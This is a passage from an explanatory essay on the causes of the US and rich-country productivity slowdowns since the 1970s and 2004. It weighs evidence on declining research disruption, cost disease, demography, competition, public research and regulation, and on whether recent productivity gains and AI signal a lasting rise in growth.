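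One way to test for a mechanical decline is to shuffle the citations at random. Each paper keeps the same number of references and citations, but they now connect it to different papers. If scores still fall in the shuffled data, the cause of that fall can't be a change in how disruptive the discoveries are. Holst and colleagues found that scores did fall, almost exactly as in the real data. Park and colleagues answered that the shuffling leaves R almost unchanged, which makes the two trends similar whatever the cause. With R left out of the formula, scores declined in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data, which is their best evidence that some of the decline is genuine.

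Other evidence doesn't depend on citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared the features of successive models of cars and mobile phones and found declines there too. The studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many apply similar indexes to overlapping databases, and three of the five researchers who compiled the list also wrote the 2023 paper. The list also includes exceptions, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014.

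The remaining decline does little to show which explanation is right. Park and colleagues argued in 2023 that the decline counts against the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. But missing references and longer reference lists would also lower scores in every field at once, so their argument depends on the index being reliable. Their evidence on the burden of knowledge is mixed. As the stock of work in a field grew, papers became more disruptive and patents less so. They favor another explanation, that researchers now cite a narrower range of work and more of it is old or their own. This pattern is associated with lower scores but may not cause them.

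### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI solved several mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 ("OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning", The Decoder, May 2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s ("I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson, November 2026). These were far from easy discoveries, since mathematics is one of the oldest sciences and many talented people had already tried them. The results weaken the claim that discovery must slow as problems get harder, because a better tool can more than make up for the difficulty. They also suggest a way around the burden of knowledge, since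 an AI model can absorb far more of the literature than any person has time to read. But progress in biology may not speed up as much, because a computer can check a formal proof, while laboratory experiments and clinical trials have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

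## Causes outside the laboratory

Growth can slow even if researchers discover as much as before. Spending may shift towards services that are hard to improve, the workforce may stop growing, or firms may become slower to adopt each other's inventions. Governments may also spend less on research or forbid the use of its results. In *Why is productivity slowing down?*, Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022) say that a cause has to be large enough to explain the slowdown, has to begin before it, and should be present in most rich countries, since almost all of them slowed at about the same time. In their data, American labour productivity growth fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 2.62% a year in 1998–2005 to 1.00% in 2006–2017. Bergeaud's figures show a fall of 1.1 points for the slowdown of the 1970s.

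### The shift to services

In 1967 the economist William Baumol showed that a whole economy can slow down even though none of its industries does. In an economy of 100 workers, 50 might make goods and 50 care for the sick. If each goods worker produces 3% more every year while each carer looks after the same number of patients, productivity initially grows by 1.5% overall. If people always want goods and care in the same proportion, workers move from goods to care. After about 23 years each goods worker produces twice as much, so 33 goods workers and 67 carers keep the proportion the same, and overall growth is only 1%. After 47 years, 20 workers make all the goods and growth is 0.6%, although each industry is still improving as fast as at the start. People have 60% more of both goods and care. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease because care also becomes more expensive relative to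 goods.

Productivity is hard to raise in many services because the worker's time is a large part of what the customer pays for. The economist Dietrich Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, compares a restaurant with a laptop factory. Diners complain if half the staff are missing, but laptop buyers can't tell how many people made their machine.

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, calculated how fast American TFP would have grown if each of 63 industries had kept the share of output it had around 1950.

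| Annual US TFP growth, % | With the industries of about 1950 | Actual | Loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The shift reduced TFP growth by an average of 0.24 percentage points a year, but it can explain a slowdown only when that loss grows. The loss did not grow in the 1970s, and TFP growth would have fallen just as far with the old mix of industries. The loss more than doubled in the 1980s, when TFP growth would otherwise have begun to recover. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, it rose by 0.27 points, a third of the fall in TFP growth. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown*, which gives an earlier estimate by the same economists,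 also attributes to the shift a third of the fall in labour productivity growth between 1947–1967 and 1987–2007.

Cost disease is a poor explanation for the slowdown after 2004, because the loss it caused was shrinking by then. Using a different method, Goldin and colleagues find that movement between industries explains only 0.02 points of the 1.6-point slowdown in the United States, though it explains 0.41 points in Germany.

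*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* describes two objections to the theory. Statisticians may underestimate improvements in services. Many services are also inputs to other products, so even a small improvement in them helps the industries that buy them. Measurement error probably explains some of the worst figures. Recorded productivity in American restaurants, for example, has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1947. Duernecker and colleagues point out that this could happen if expensive restaurants with more staff replaced cheap ones and the statistics didn't account for the better food.

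Other industries use services as inputs, so changes in service productivity can raise or lower productivity across the economy. The Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) uses an eight-industry model to estimate that a given TFP gain in business and information services now raises national productivity much more than it did decades ago. The United States benefited because TFP in these services grew strongly there between 1999 and 2019. In Germany, Italy and Spain it fell, which hurt national productivity more than the same decline would have decades earlier.

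Cost disease should weaken in the United States. Goods are down to about a fifth of the economy, so little activity is left to shift from goods to services. Productivity growth also differs greatly among services, at 4.7% a year in broadcasting and telecommunications and 0.1% in hospitals and nursing homes, and Duernecker and colleagues find that customers partly switch to the services that are getting cheaper. They expect the loss in productivity growth over the next sixty years to be less than half the post-war figure. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) are less hopeful about Europe, where services with stagnant productivity have expanded greatly.

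### Smaller families and less extra schooling

In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath (2021) argues that slow growth is largely a result of success, since people could afford more services only because goods had become so cheap. He gives even more weight to smaller families. He divides American growth in output per person as follows.

| Contribution to annual growth, percentage points | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
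|---|---|---|---|
| Workers as a share of the population | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Schooling | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| Work experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| Hours per worker | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Productivity | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| Total | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

The share of Americans in work rose as the baby boomers took jobs and fell as they retired, because they had fewer children than their parents. Vollrath attributes the smaller families to the pill, higher living standards and better careers for women, and says nobody would give these up for faster growth. In his final tally, smaller families and ageing account for 0.80 percentage points of the slowdown, and the shift to services accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.25 points come from workers and firms moving less between jobs, industries and places, and the tally doesn't include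 slower invention as a cause.

The tally doesn't quite follow from the table. Vollrath assigns 0.45 points to the shift to services and the decline in movement, which both work through productivity, but productivity growth fell by only 0.25 points. The tally also has no separate entry for schooling, whose contribution fell by 0.39 points.

A larger limitation is that Vollrath explains income per person, whereas the slowdowns in the 1970s and after 2004 were in output per hour. When someone retires, output per person falls, but output per hour does not necessarily fall. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, also notes that Vollrath's book is not about the slowdown around 1970. Its 1950–2000 baseline averages the fast years before 1973 with the slow decades that followed, which makes the later fall in productivity growth look small. Vollrath makes a strong case that Americans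 should have expected slower income growth after 2000, but a much weaker one that technology kept its earlier pace.

Schooling affects output per hour. The average worker's education rose quickly as high school and then college became common, and it could not keep rising at that rate. But this rise slowed too gradually to explain a sudden slowdown in productivity. Goldin and colleagues estimate that changes in the make-up of the American workforce added 0.16 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 2005 and 0.17 points afterwards. In Britain, by contrast, the contribution of such changes fell by 0.39 points. TFP growth also slowed in figures that adjust for education.

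### Competition and the spread of ideas

Productivity can rise without new inventions if better firms take business from worse ones. Suppose one bakery makes 30 loaves per hour of work and another makes 10. If each employs half the bakers, the average is 20. If the better bakery expands until it employs three-quarters of them, the average rises to 25, though neither bakery has improved. Economists call this a gain in allocative efficiency.

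Such gains depend on "business dynamism", the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close. New firms made up about 13% of American employers around 1980 and about 8% in the 2010s. Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), in *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, report that dynamism has been slowing since the 1980s, and more markedly since the 2000s.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in Asterisk that ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. This would reconcile weak growth with Fort and colleagues' evidence that firms obtain as many patents per research dollar as before. Tadepalli relies on a 2017 study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as ever but that less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. The stock market also values the average patent less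 than it used to.

In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) modeled each industry as a leading firm and a lagging firm that sometimes catches up. They tested changes in corporate tax, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and the chance of catching up, and found that a lower chance of catching up best explains the American data. They suspect that large firms use patents to block rivals, since the 1% of firms that innovate most now create and buy a much larger share of all patents.

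Akcigit and Ates describe this as slower diffusion of knowledge. Tadepalli objects that their model doesn't show why laggards stay behind, and that the cause could equally be regulation or a lack of finance. Tadepalli also treats their result and Decker's as the same problem, but the two are hard to reconcile. If laggards are falling further behind, the leaders are the productive firms, and their growing share of the market should raise average productivity, but in Decker's data the productive firms are losing ground.

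Goldin and colleagues estimate that slower gains in allocative efficiency reduced American productivity growth by 0.38 percentage points after 2005, about a quarter of the slowdown. They consider shares from 3% to 41% plausible, because economists disagree about whether the rise of large firms is harmful. Software and brands cost a lot to create but little to reuse, so an efficient firm may naturally grow large and charge well above the cost of each extra unit. Vollrath finds that the shift towards industries with high markups kept growth from falling further.

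Investors may also have become worse at turning ideas into products. James, Kotak and Tsomocos (2022), in *Ideas, Idea Processing, and TFP Growth in the US*, argue that when financial markets judge firms badly, managers prefer quick projects that prove their worth early to slower, more innovative ones. They infer how many firms were innovating in each year since 1850 from how much share prices varied between firms, because quick projects make prices vary more. They find one period of high innovation, from 1946 to 1969, which followed the financial reforms of the 1930s and 1940s. They conclude that weaker financial markets, rather than a shortage of ideas, caused the slowdown after 1970.

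The argument is original but depends on a long chain of assumptions. It treats 1980–2019 as one period of low innovation, so it can't explain why growth slowed midway through. It also fits poorly with Bergeaud's figures, in which TFP grew faster in 1913–1950 than in the quarter-century after the reforms.

### Public research

Federal research spending peaked at almost 2% of American GDP in the mid-1960s, during the race to the Moon, and had fallen to about 0.7% by the late 2010s. Private firms more than made up the difference, but they have less reason to pay for basic science, because much of the benefit goes to others.

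Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated the effect of public research on productivity in a 2023 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Governments may fund research because the economy is already doing well, so simply comparing funding with productivity would mislead. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied post-war changes in five large agencies' research budgets that had little to do with the state of the economy. After an increase in non-defence funding, patents and other signs of innovation rose first, and productivity rose roughly a decade later. They estimate an annual return of 150% to 300%, and attribute about a quarter of TFP growth in American business since the war to government research.

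The quarter of post-war TFP growth attributed to public research is about 0.3 percentage points a year. Public research presumably added more than that in the years after the 1960s boom and less since, so the decline could account for a few tenths of a point of the slowdown. The timing fits the 1970s fairly well, given the delay between research and its effect on productivity. The main uncertainty is that the estimate depends on a small number of budget changes, prominently those for the space programme.

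The timing fits the slowdown after 2004 much less well. Goldin and colleagues found no dramatic change in research policy shared by the five countries they studied, and government research funding across rich countries did not level off until 2010. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Goldin and colleagues suggest that health research may raise national productivity less than other research, partly because gains in health may spread less to other industries, though they say the question needs more study.

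### Rules and energy

Thiel blames stagnation largely on regulation. He contrasts the world of "bits", where programmers can release software without permission, with the world of "atoms", where engineers need approval for a new reactor or aircraft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* (2023) quotes his best-known line, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." It calls his explanation the social theory of stagnation, because the theory holds that no physical limit prevents faster progress.

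J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, makes the same complaint in *Where Is My Flying Car?* Hall estimates that the energy available to civilization had grown by about 7% a year since the first steam engines, until energy use per person levelled off in the 1970s. Hall compared mid-century science fiction predictions with what happened and found that the technologies that needed the most energy were the least likely to have arrived. Hall blames regulation and hostility to energy use, above all to nuclear power.

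Economists in the 1980s put more weight on energy prices. According to Goldin and colleagues, Michael Bruno attributed much of the slowdown of 1973–1979 to firms adapting their equipment to expensive oil. Others thought firms had scrapped machines that used a lot of fuel early. The timing fits at first, but oil prices collapsed in 1986 and productivity growth didn't recover for another decade. The oil shocks were also too small to explain the slowdown. Baqaee's higher estimate of their damage was 0.61% of world output, about what the United States lost in six months of slower productivity growth.

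A rule can hold back progress only if the technology would have worked without the rule. One way to test this is to look at places where the rule didn't apply.

Nuclear power partly passes this test. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the cost of building reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply for reactors begun from the late 1960s onwards, while South Korean costs fell, so reactors don't inevitably become more expensive. But safety rules caused only part of the American increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and they were cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

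Regulation explains little of the failure of supersonic passenger flight. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, but Concorde could still fly at full speed across the Atlantic, its best market in the world. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, because they burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The ban may still have discouraged engineers from developing something quieter and cheaper. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, which should eventually show how much it mattered.

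Building permits are a more persuasive case. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2024 that local land-use rules keep housing projects small, which keeps builders too small to invest in better methods. The number of homes completed per worker in the United States rose between 1940 and 1970, so construction can improve. The decline after 1970 coincided with stricter rules, and builders are smaller and less productive where the rules are strictest. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that residential builders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

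Even large gains in these industries would have added little to national growth. If cheap reactors had halved the cost of American electricity over fifty years, they would have added about 0.03 points a year, because Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity. A 60% improvement across all of construction, which makes up 9% of GDP, would have added less than 0.1 points. Hall's case therefore depends on cheap energy creating large new industries, such as flying cars, whose contribution nobody can measure because they don't exist.

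Broader studies of regulation also can't detect products that nobody was allowed to sell. Vollrath cites evidence that American states and industries with more regulation grew slightly faster, if anything. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, cites a finding by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok that federal regulation alone can't explain the decline in business dynamism. These studies make it unlikely that rules slowed existing industries across the board.

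### Which explanations fit

The table gives a rough judgement of each explanation. The sizes come from different periods and methods, and several are upper estimates.

| Explanation | Rough size, percentage points a year | Fits the 1970s? | Fits about 2004? | Fits other rich countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to services | 0.3 by the 1980s | Only from the 1980s | No | Mainly Germany |
| Smaller families and ageing | 0.8, for output per person | No | Only for output per person | Yes |
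| Less extra schooling | 0.4, gradually | Unlikely | No | Britain, partly Germany |
| Weaker competition and diffusion | 0.4 (range 0.05–0.7) | No, too late | Yes | Disputed |
| Less public research | A few tenths | Yes | Poorly | Little evidence |
| Expensive energy | Small | Yes, at first | Poorly | Yes |
| Regulation | Under 0.1 each for electricity and construction | Yes | No | Rules vary widely |

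None of these causes fits both slowdowns well. The slowdown of the 1970s probably had several causes, since energy, regulation and public research all changed at about the right time. For the slowdown after 2004, weaker competition is the only cause that fits the timing and had a substantial effect on output per hour.

The pattern across industries suggests that the later slowdown came partly because businesses had already made the easiest gains from computers and the internet. Manufacturing accounts for 47% of the American fall in labour productivity growth, wholesale and retail trade for 27%, and finance for 16%. Goldin and colleagues cite several studies showing that the industries responsible for most of the slowdown were those that had sped up in the preceding decade. Ageing and general overregulation can't easily explain this, because neither should mainly affect the industries that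 had just done best. Some studies also find a sharp slowdown among the makers of information technology, which counts against Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms.

Goldin and colleagues added up the causes they could measure for the United States.

| Cause | Share of the 1.61-point slowdown, percentage points | Plausible range, % of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Less investment because of the financial crisis | 0.35 | 11 to 33 |
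| Less investment for longer-term reasons | 0.35 | 11 to 33 |
| Changes in the workforce | −0.01 | −10 to 22 |
| Measurement error | 0.21 | 0 to 25 |
| Fewer spillovers from software, research and other intangibles | 0.28 | 0 to 25 |
| Slower growth of trade | 0.13 | 0 to 16 |
| Slower gains in allocative efficiency | 0.38 | 3 to 41 |
| Total | 1.70 | 15 to 195 |

Together, these causes account for 105% of the slowdown, which apparently leaves nothing for slower discovery to explain. But the same method accounts for only 0.54 points of France's 0.99-point slowdown, and for 2.05 points in Japan, where growth fell by only 0.82. Goldin and colleagues warn that the causes overlap and that the total includes only causes with published estimates. They did not estimate the effect of technology itself.

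The overlap can be large for investment, because slower TFP growth itself reduces investment. In the standard growth model that Fernald and colleagues describe, if workers receive two-thirds of income, each percentage point lost from TFP growth eventually lowers labor productivity growth by another half a point through lower investment. TFP growth fell by 0.91 points in Goldin and colleagues' data, so about 0.46 of the 0.70 points they attribute to weak investment could result from slower TFP growth rather than being a separate cause.

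Demography and competition overlap too. EIG cites work by Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin, who found that slower growth of the labour supply was an important reason why Americans started fewer firms. Weaker competition may also be linked to the fading computer boom. In a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, cheaper information technology first lets efficient firms expand into new markets, which raises productivity for some years. Once those firms dominate, their rivals have less reason to innovate, and growth falls. If this happened, weaker competition and the end of the computer boom are part of the same process, and adding their effects would count some of the slowdown twice.

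## Whether the rise in US productivity since 2022 ends the slowdown

American productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s. In the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm businesses produced 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, according to the preliminary official figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

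The rise in US productivity growth since 2022 is closer to a return to normal than to a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts average growth since 1947 at 2.1% a year. Huiyu Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives slightly different figures for all businesses in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026): output per hour grew by 3.3% a year in 1996–2004, 1.5% in 2005–2022 and 2.5% from 2023 to mid-2026. If the new pace lasted, it would reverse a little over half of the slowdown that began around 2005.

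Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, because the BLS often revises it. The BLS first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%, and by August it had cut that to 1.6%. It has since raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. The 3.6% annual rate it reported for the third quarter may change as much. A more important revision came in March 2026, when the BLS lowered its count of hours worked in six quarters of 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. That revision and the newly reported fourth quarter raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. This is a large change, because growth since 2019 has been only 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in 2007–2019.

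TFP has risen less than labour productivity. The yearly figures in the table come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, and the averages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column is the difference between the other two, which comes from more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

| Annual growth, % | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital per hour and skills |
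|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| 2022 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Output per hour fell in 2022, so some of the growth since then is a rebound. Growth averaged 2.5% a year over 2023–2025, but including 2022 lowers the average to 1.5%, which is no better than before the pandemic. Measuring from 2019 avoids most of the distortion caused by the 2022 fall. Measured this way, total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point improvement in labour productivity growth, though TFP growth nearly halved in 2025.

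The San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted TFP removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Bureau has since raised its estimate of output for that quarter, but the change would add only about 0.1 percentage points to this growth.

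### How to recognize a new era

Productivity can grow quickly for several years without any change in its long-run trend. A firm that asks more of its existing staff, or lays off people it didn't need, raises output per hour once, and productivity growth then falls back. A major new technology can keep raising productivity for a decade, as computers did after 1995. Such a technology should eventually raise utilization-adjusted TFP and increase output as well as reduce the hours needed to produce it.

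The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the US is now in a period of high productivity growth. Its statistical model, like Kahn and Rich's model of the slowdown in the 2000s, assumes that the economy switches between periods of high and low average growth.

A hypothetical example shows why it takes years to tell whether the slowdown has ended. Suppose productivity grows at an average of 3% a year in good periods and 1.5% in bad ones, and a typical quarter misses the average by 3 points in either direction. One quarter of growth at a 3% annual rate is then only about 1.13 times as likely in a good period as in a bad one, and twelve such quarters are about 4.5 times as likely. Someone who initially put the chance of a good period at 20% would raise it to only 53% after those three years.

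The Fed's actual results were similar. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

The signals were also mixed early in the computer boom. When the bank's economists reran the model with data only up to 1997, by which time the boom had started, both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity again gave the more optimistic reading. Economists in 1997 knew even less than this exercise suggests, because it uses figures that statisticians later corrected. Mary Daly, the bank's president, argued in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that transformations take time and that central bankers need to look for early indicators.

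The comparison shows that a new boom is possible but not that it is likely, because it starts from a period known to have ended in a boom. Interpreting a reading of 57% also requires knowing how often the model gave such readings when no boom followed.

Luck points out that output grew by about 5% a year in 1995–2000, well above its usual 3%. Since 2022, by contrast, it has grown at roughly its pre-pandemic pace, and productivity has risen because firms added far fewer hours of work. To Luck, this looks more like the recovery from the 2009 recession than like the 1990s. Manufacturing has also contributed little this time, whereas makers of durable goods led the computer boom. Manufacturing output per hour has grown by only 0.5% a year since the end of 2019.

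Slow growth in hours doesn't settle the matter, though. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that the labour force is growing slowly. If firms can't find more workers but still increase output at the old rate, they really have become more productive. Luck also describes hours as falling, but by the Bureau's count they fell by only 0.1% in 2024 and rose by 0.4% in 2025.

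### Investment, surplus workers or AI

The San Francisco Fed's economists suggest that labour productivity has outpaced TFP because firms have invested heavily in AI and data centres, giving each worker more capital. The Bureau's figures support only part of this. Capital per hour grew by 2.7% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, against 1.8% a year in 2007–2019. But total capital grew by 2.7% in both years, hardly faster than the 2.4% of the earlier period, and much of the faster growth per hour came from slow growth in hours worked. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed less to capital growth in 2024 than in 2022 or 2023. Spending on data centres was much higher in 2025, so AI investment may account for more of the recent growth than of the growth in 2023 and 2024, but the Bureau has not yet published the detailed figures for 2025.

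Luck prefers an explanation based on surplus workers. Many firms kept staff through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover soon, a practice economists call labour hoarding. Demand recovered slowly, so for a while these firms had more people than they needed. By hiring less or not replacing those who left, they could later produce the same output in fewer hours. This raises productivity only until the surplus is gone.

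To test this, Luck compared industries. If AI were behind the rise, the industries most exposed to it should have cut back most on labour or had the fastest productivity growth. He tried six measures of exposure, one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries slowed their use of labour after 2022, or where productivity growth picked up by 2024. But industries that had held on to more workers through 2021 slowed their use of labour more. This held when Luck included labour hoarding and each AI measure in the same regression.

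This is good evidence that AI was not transforming whole industries by 2024. It is weaker evidence that hoarding explains the rise in productivity. Luck finds that hoarding predicts slower growth in hours, but does not show that it predicts faster growth in output per hour. Hours in an industry that employed unusually many people in 2021 would probably have grown more slowly afterwards in any case.

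Labour hoarding would also have to be large to explain the rise. By Luck's figures, labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. For hoarding to explain the whole increase over three years, about 3% of the hours that Americans worked in 2022 must have produced nothing. Some surplus labour is plausible, since output per hour fell by 1.6% that year. But the surplus has to run out, so each further year of 2% growth will make this explanation harder to believe.

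The answer matters for public finances, because the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast in February 2026. Luck estimates that the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the part of the increase due to labour proved temporary.

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per worker rose by 13.7% in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, and by 2.2% in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) suggests that AI may be responsible for the sector's growth. This doesn't contradict Luck, whose industry productivity figures stop in 2024.

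Productivity growth in the information sector was already exceptional, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010, so about 6 points need a new explanation. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers but produces roughly 5.5% of GDP, so 6 extra points of growth there would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth. That is around a third of the gap between last year's national figure and the 1.2% average since 2010.

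That would be a substantial contribution from one sector, but the estimate rests on a single year, and the sector includes companies that sell AI as well as companies that use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI model developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Data centres also need a lot of equipment and very few staff, which raises output per worker through capital deepening. The AI industry's fast growth is a real gain, but it isn't evidence that accountants or hospitals have become more productive.

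Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that most of the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. The timing supports them, since the Bureau's figures imply that labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year in the three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though the pandemic makes that average unreliable. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Company managers increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have a reason to sound optimistic.

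### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes the same puzzle with AI. One explanation is that firms have to reorganize before a general-purpose technology makes them more productive, and statisticians don't count most of the work of reorganizing as investment.

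Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes four of them off production to redesign its procedures around AI. Its hours are unchanged and its recorded output falls by 4%, so its measured productivity also falls by 4%. The four workers are producing something valuable, a better-organized firm, but the accounts don't include it. If the redesign later raises output by 10%, measured productivity jumps, because the statistics include the extra output but not the investment that produced it. Measured productivity first dips below its true path and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

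Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed this "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Measured growth is too low only while hidden investment is rising relative to output. If the firm in the example keeps four workers on the redesign every year, its measured productivity is too low but grows at the normal rate.

The J-curve predicts that measured TFP will grow slowly in the first years of AI adoption and faster later. The near-zero growth in the San Francisco Fed's index is consistent with this, but equally with AI having had little effect. The J-curve also can't explain why labour productivity has grown so much faster than TFP, since hidden investment lowers both measures in the same way.

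American businesses produce about $23 trillion a year, so their unrecorded spending on AI would have to rise by about $230 billion every year to account for one percentage point of unmeasured productivity growth. By the third year, it would be nearly $700 billion higher than at the start. This is hard to reconcile with Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms make little use of AI.

The upswing may also take a long time. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after allowing for the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening by about 0.3 points a year, decades after firms began buying computers. The J-curve is therefore a poor basis for confidence, because weak TFP over the next few years would not refute it.

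### Whether AI could raise growth for good

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in a 2024 paper called "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". It applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu used earlier estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27% on average, which reduces total costs by 14.4% because labour is only part of the cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

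Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in a 2024 paper, "AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?", but chose their inputs from a wider range of studies. Their estimates ran from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also measured how much electricity and information technology had added to American growth, and concluded that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it had a similar effect.

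The formula multiplies its inputs, so modest disagreements about each one produce a large disagreement about the total. If AI affected 50% of tasks, firms used it profitably in half of those, and costs fell by 25%, the gain would be 6.25% over ten years. That is more than nine times Acemoglu's figure, although each input is less than three times his.

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which is a small part of what AI does today, and the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots that helped people write or answer customers. AI models can now complete much longer tasks, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make them three times more efficient each year. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Aghion and Bunel's median forecast is more reasonable, and by Bergeaud's figures it would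 offset more than half of the fall in American TFP growth after 2005. However, their historical comparison assumes that AI will resemble two of the most successful technologies ever invented.

Both forecasts cover about ten years. Once firms have used AI wherever it saves money, the formula gives no further gain and growth returns to its earlier rate. A permanent increase in the growth rate would have to come from research.

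Oded Galor, a Brown University economist who studies growth across human history, argued in November 2026 that AI could free innovation from the limits set by the size of the human population. In the semi-endogenous models described earlier, population growth sets the long-run rate of economic growth. AI systems that did research would remove that limit for as long as firms could keep adding computing power.

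In the published version of their study, Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the rate at which research gets harder, at 3.1, slightly below the 3.4 in their working paper. With that value, research effort that grew by 10% a year would sustain TFP growth of about 3.2% a year, faster than in any period of Bergeaud's American figures. A single tenfold increase in effort would eventually leave TFP about twice as high as otherwise, without raising its long-run growth. Galor's argument therefore requires research by AI to keep expanding and AI to replace researchers rather than just help them. If every discovery still needs a human decision or a slow experiment, the number of people and laboratories will continue to limit growth.

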